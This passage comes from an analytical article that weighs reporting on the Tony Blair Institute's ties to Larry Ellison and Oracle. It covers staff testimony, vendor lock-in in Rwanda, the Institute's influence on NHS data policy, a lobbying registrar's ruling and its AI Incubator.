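Two employees also said that sections about risks began to disappear from their draft reports. Agência Pública's version says "higher-ups" removed them. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, one of the few to give his name, worked on Covid vaccine delivery in Africa as a TBI data analyst in 2022 and 2023. He said senior colleagues dismissed his warnings about unreliable power supplies and cyber security. "You have to downplay those negative things," he said. In its published replies, TBI does not address the missing risk sections or his account.

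### How much weight the testimony can bear

The journalists do not explain how they found the 29 or how many others they approached. TBI had more than 900 staff at the time, so the 29 were at most about 3 per cent of current and former staff. Unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters, and some of those interviewed had left because of Ellison's influence, so the interviews cannot show how common these experiences were. But more than a dozen of the former staff had advised governments or drawn up policy across nine countries, so a single bad team is unlikely to explain their accounts. Not all of them said they had promoted Oracle. Some complained of technology projects that were harmful or badly suited to the country.

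Lighthouse Reports leads investigations that its media partners publish in their own versions, and it undertakes to hold those partners to high standards of fact-checking. The versions of this story differ. In the New Statesman, a former senior adviser says that "Oracle and TBI are inseparable" on technology policy. Agência Pública also quotes the adviser as saying that TBI's role is to go to developing economies and "sell them Larry Ellison's gear". Geoghegan and Bulman write that some staff doubted Oracle's technology was always in a country's best interests, while Agência Pública writes that some had to push it knowing that it was not. Geoghegan and Bulman's more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

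Documents support part of the story: TBI's accounts confirm the spread of technology work, the journalists saw the Ethiopian draft, and papers released under freedom of information law record TBI's dealings with British ministers and officials. The claims about the calendar invitations, the missing risk sections and the jokes in Nairobi rely on people's memories. A draft with a risk section, shown alongside the published report without it, would be much stronger evidence, but the journalists did not publish such a comparison.

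### Rwanda and the cost of leaving Oracle

Some former staff worried about vendor lock-in, where a customer depends so heavily on one supplier that leaving costs more than staying. To replace a database that holds its records, a ministry must move the data, rewrite the software built around the database and retrain its staff, so the supplier can raise its prices considerably before the ministry leaves. One former employee feared that TBI was "trapping" governments in Oracle cloud services that were "initially free but will start charging in future".

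In 2021, Rwanda had already issued a public tender for a new database system, citing the "very high cost for support and licensing for Oracle systems" and a wish to move to something affordable.

The tender is good evidence that dependence on Oracle can be expensive for a poor country, but weaker evidence against TBI. Rwanda had only recently adopted the TBI and Oracle vaccination system, so the bills it complained about probably came from older Oracle software. No published reporting shows that TBI had recommended that software. The tender also shows that Rwanda, a long-standing TBI client, felt free to look for alternatives to Oracle, though not whether it managed to switch.

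TBI replies that it takes no part in its clients' technology purchases. That would rule out helping to choose a winning bid, but advice can influence a purchase much earlier. For example, an adviser who helps a ministry decide that it needs a single national cloud database has already narrowed the list of possible suppliers.

### NHS data

The National Health Service (NHS) holds health records on Britain's population going back to 1948, which drug companies and AI developers could use profitably. Geoghegan and Bulman put the records' potential commercial value at up to £10 billion a year, and Agência Pública puts it at $5 billion to $10 billion. Neither names a source for the estimate. TBI's critics claim that TBI shares Ellison's views on this data, that it has unusual access to the ministers who decide what happens to the data, and that Oracle benefits commercially.

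No one seriously disputes that TBI and Ellison agree. At a summit in Dubai in February 2025, Ellison told Blair that a country should first "unify all of their data" for an AI model to use, and complained that the NHS's data was "fragmented". Two weeks later TBI published a paper on the National Data Library. In it, TBI called Britain's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose". The library was a Labour manifesto proposal for making better use of government data, and its design was still unsettled.

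TBI had held this view for some time, even though the timing suggests that it was repeating its donor's words. In May 2024 it called for a "single front door" to NHS data and for hosting the data outside the NHS, under government control. Blair praised unified health records in a video for Oracle in 2022. The direct grants began in 2021, before both statements, so these dates cannot show whether the money shaped TBI's opinion or whether Ellison gave to people who already agreed with him.

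The claim about TBI's access to government is the best documented of the three. Less than two months after Labour won the July 2024 election, the health department invited in Charlotte Refsum, TBI's director of health policy. Felix Greaves, the department's head of digital policy, asked her to help design a public consultation on a digital health ID and patient records held by family doctors. Refsum then joined a government working group on data and technology for the NHS's ten-year plan, and the finished plan contained both of TBI's proposals from May 2024.

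Blair also lobbied Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, in person. He told Kyle that there was "no other solution to productivity, no other route to growth" than AI, and encouraged him to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research company in Oxford that Ellison funds. In May 2025 Kyle told his officials to work with TBI on the National Data Library and sent them TBI's early work on the project.

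Staff also moved between TBI and the government's technology department. TBI paid Tom Westgarth's salary while he worked in the department on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Geoghegan and colleagues reported that Kirsty Innes, who had run TBI's digital government unit, became a special adviser there in September 2025. Shone (2026) found in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* that TBI had hired the civil servant leading the government's AI programme, then lent them straight back to do the same job. He called this a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from exploiting their contacts. The Ellison Institute of Technology also placed senior staff in the department.

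Some of this access would probably have existed without Ellison. Kyle had been an adviser during Blair's second term as prime minister, and TBI was cultivating him before Labour took office. In 2023 it paid for him to attend its science and technology programme in Brussels, according to openDemocracy (2026). He met Oracle on a trip to the United States the following year, but a Labour donor and the consulting firm Hakluyt paid for that trip. Ellison's money matters more for the secondments, because few think tanks can afford to lend staff to the government free of charge.

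The government replied that it engages with a "wide range of stakeholders" and publishes details of ministers' meetings. Despite the criticism, the Treasury enlisted TBI and large technology companies in February 2026 to advise on using AI in public services (The Guardian, *Treasury Enlists Blair Think Tank to Advise on AI Integration*, 2026). Campaigners compared the move to "inviting in foxes to consult on the future of the henhouse".

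The evidence that Oracle benefited is much weaker. In an August 2024 paper, TBI said there were "good reasons" for building new digital health records on an existing system run by Oracle. It called an alternative, the £330 million data platform run by the American company Palantir, "a controversial option". TBI later recommended linking data from the NHS, the tax authority and the benefits department, all of them Oracle customers.

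The August paper is hard to reconcile with TBI's statement that it advocates for no technology provider. TBI could fairly answer that a useful paper on health records has to compare the available systems, and it says that governments alone choose their suppliers. The journalists do not identify any contract that Oracle won because of TBI's advice. Wellcome, a medical research charity, is to host the new health data service that grew out of TBI's "front door" proposal, and the government will provide most of the money. Oracle's £1.1 billion in British public-sector revenue is counted from the start of 2022, well before these papers, so it does not measure what they earned the company.

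### The lobbying registrar's decision

The journalists wrote that there was no suggestion of illegality, but the press coverage prompted Britain's Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists to ask TBI whether it should have registered. On 9 December 2025, the registrar decided that TBI had not conducted unregistered consultant lobbying "in relation to the matter under investigation" (Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, *Summary of investigation*, 2025).

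The inquiry centred on TBI's meeting with the investment minister on 29 January 2025. TBI first answered that it was a not-for-profit and was not paid to lobby for others. The registrar replied that the law does not exempt not-for-profits, and asked whether anyone at the meeting was a paying client. TBI said no, and that no client pays it for any activity the law covers. The registrar relied on these assurances and closed the case six days later. The published summary mentions no inspection of TBI's contracts or donor agreements.

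Under a 2014 Act, a business must register only if it is registered for VAT, the British sales tax, and communicates with a minister or a department's most senior civil servant on behalf of a paying client. An organisation that promotes its own opinions to a minister does not need to register, however large the donations it receives. Refsum's meeting with Greaves would fall outside the Act whoever had paid for it, because Greaves was neither a minister nor his department's most senior civil servant. Blair's conversation with Kyle would fall under the Act only if a client had paid TBI for it.

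TBI can therefore cite the decision if it is accused of breaking lobbying law at that meeting. The decision does not address former staff's claims that TBI promoted Oracle to governments in Africa, because the Act covers only lobbying of the British government.

### The AI Incubator

Since spring 2025 TBI has also been trying to develop its own technology. Its AI Incubator builds tools on top of existing large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to help political leaders make decisions. Insiders told Geoghegan and colleagues that TBI plans to sell the tools to governments, particularly authoritarian ones in the Gulf, and that senior staff often compared the project to Palantir. Supporters argue that TBI understands government better than technology companies do.

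Macon-Cooney runs the unit with Laura Gilbert, who directed the British government's AI incubator and then spent four months at the Ellison Institute of Technology. The unit's reported top pay of £370,000 is more than twice TBI's total cost per employee in 2024.

By early 2026 the unit had produced little. Former employees described two unfinished products, a "delivery dashboard" to advise leaders on their decisions and a "policy black box" into which a government could "dump all their policies" for analysis. One source said the products existed only "on PowerPoint slides". Another called the whole plan "insane" because companies such as OpenAI could build the same things. Rachel Coldicutt, who runs the research firm Careful Industries, said that building tools is much harder than "selling PowerPoints" and earns a lower return unless the tools sell widely.

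No published figures show how much money TBI moved to the Incubator from its other work after Ellison reportedly dropped his plan to fund it, or which teams lost funding. TBI declined to comment, so the account comes from unnamed insiders, some of whom opposed the project.

If they are right about Ellison, the episode counts against the idea that TBI pursues AI only because he pays for it. TBI went ahead without his money and to the detriment of its other work, and one former employee said Blair sees the Incubator as his legacy. The project also creates a conflict of interest unrelated to Oracle. TBI will find it harder to claim that it is impartial about technology once it has its own products to sell to the governments it advises.

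TBI planned to open an AI centre in autumn 2026 as part of an effort to become governments' leading partner in the global AI race, according to the Politico story copied by Viral Showbiz Pinay. There was no public sign by early December 2026 that the centre had opened.

TBI published new reports on AI that September, shortly after a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off public alarm about the technology. Koopman (2026), in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, reports that TBI urged governments not to slow their adoption of AI and called for a much bigger system of independent testing. Blair wrote that AI was neither a good thing nor a bad thing but "simply the thing". The call for testing shows that TBI discusses the risks of AI in its public work, whatever happened to the risk sections in its advice to governments.
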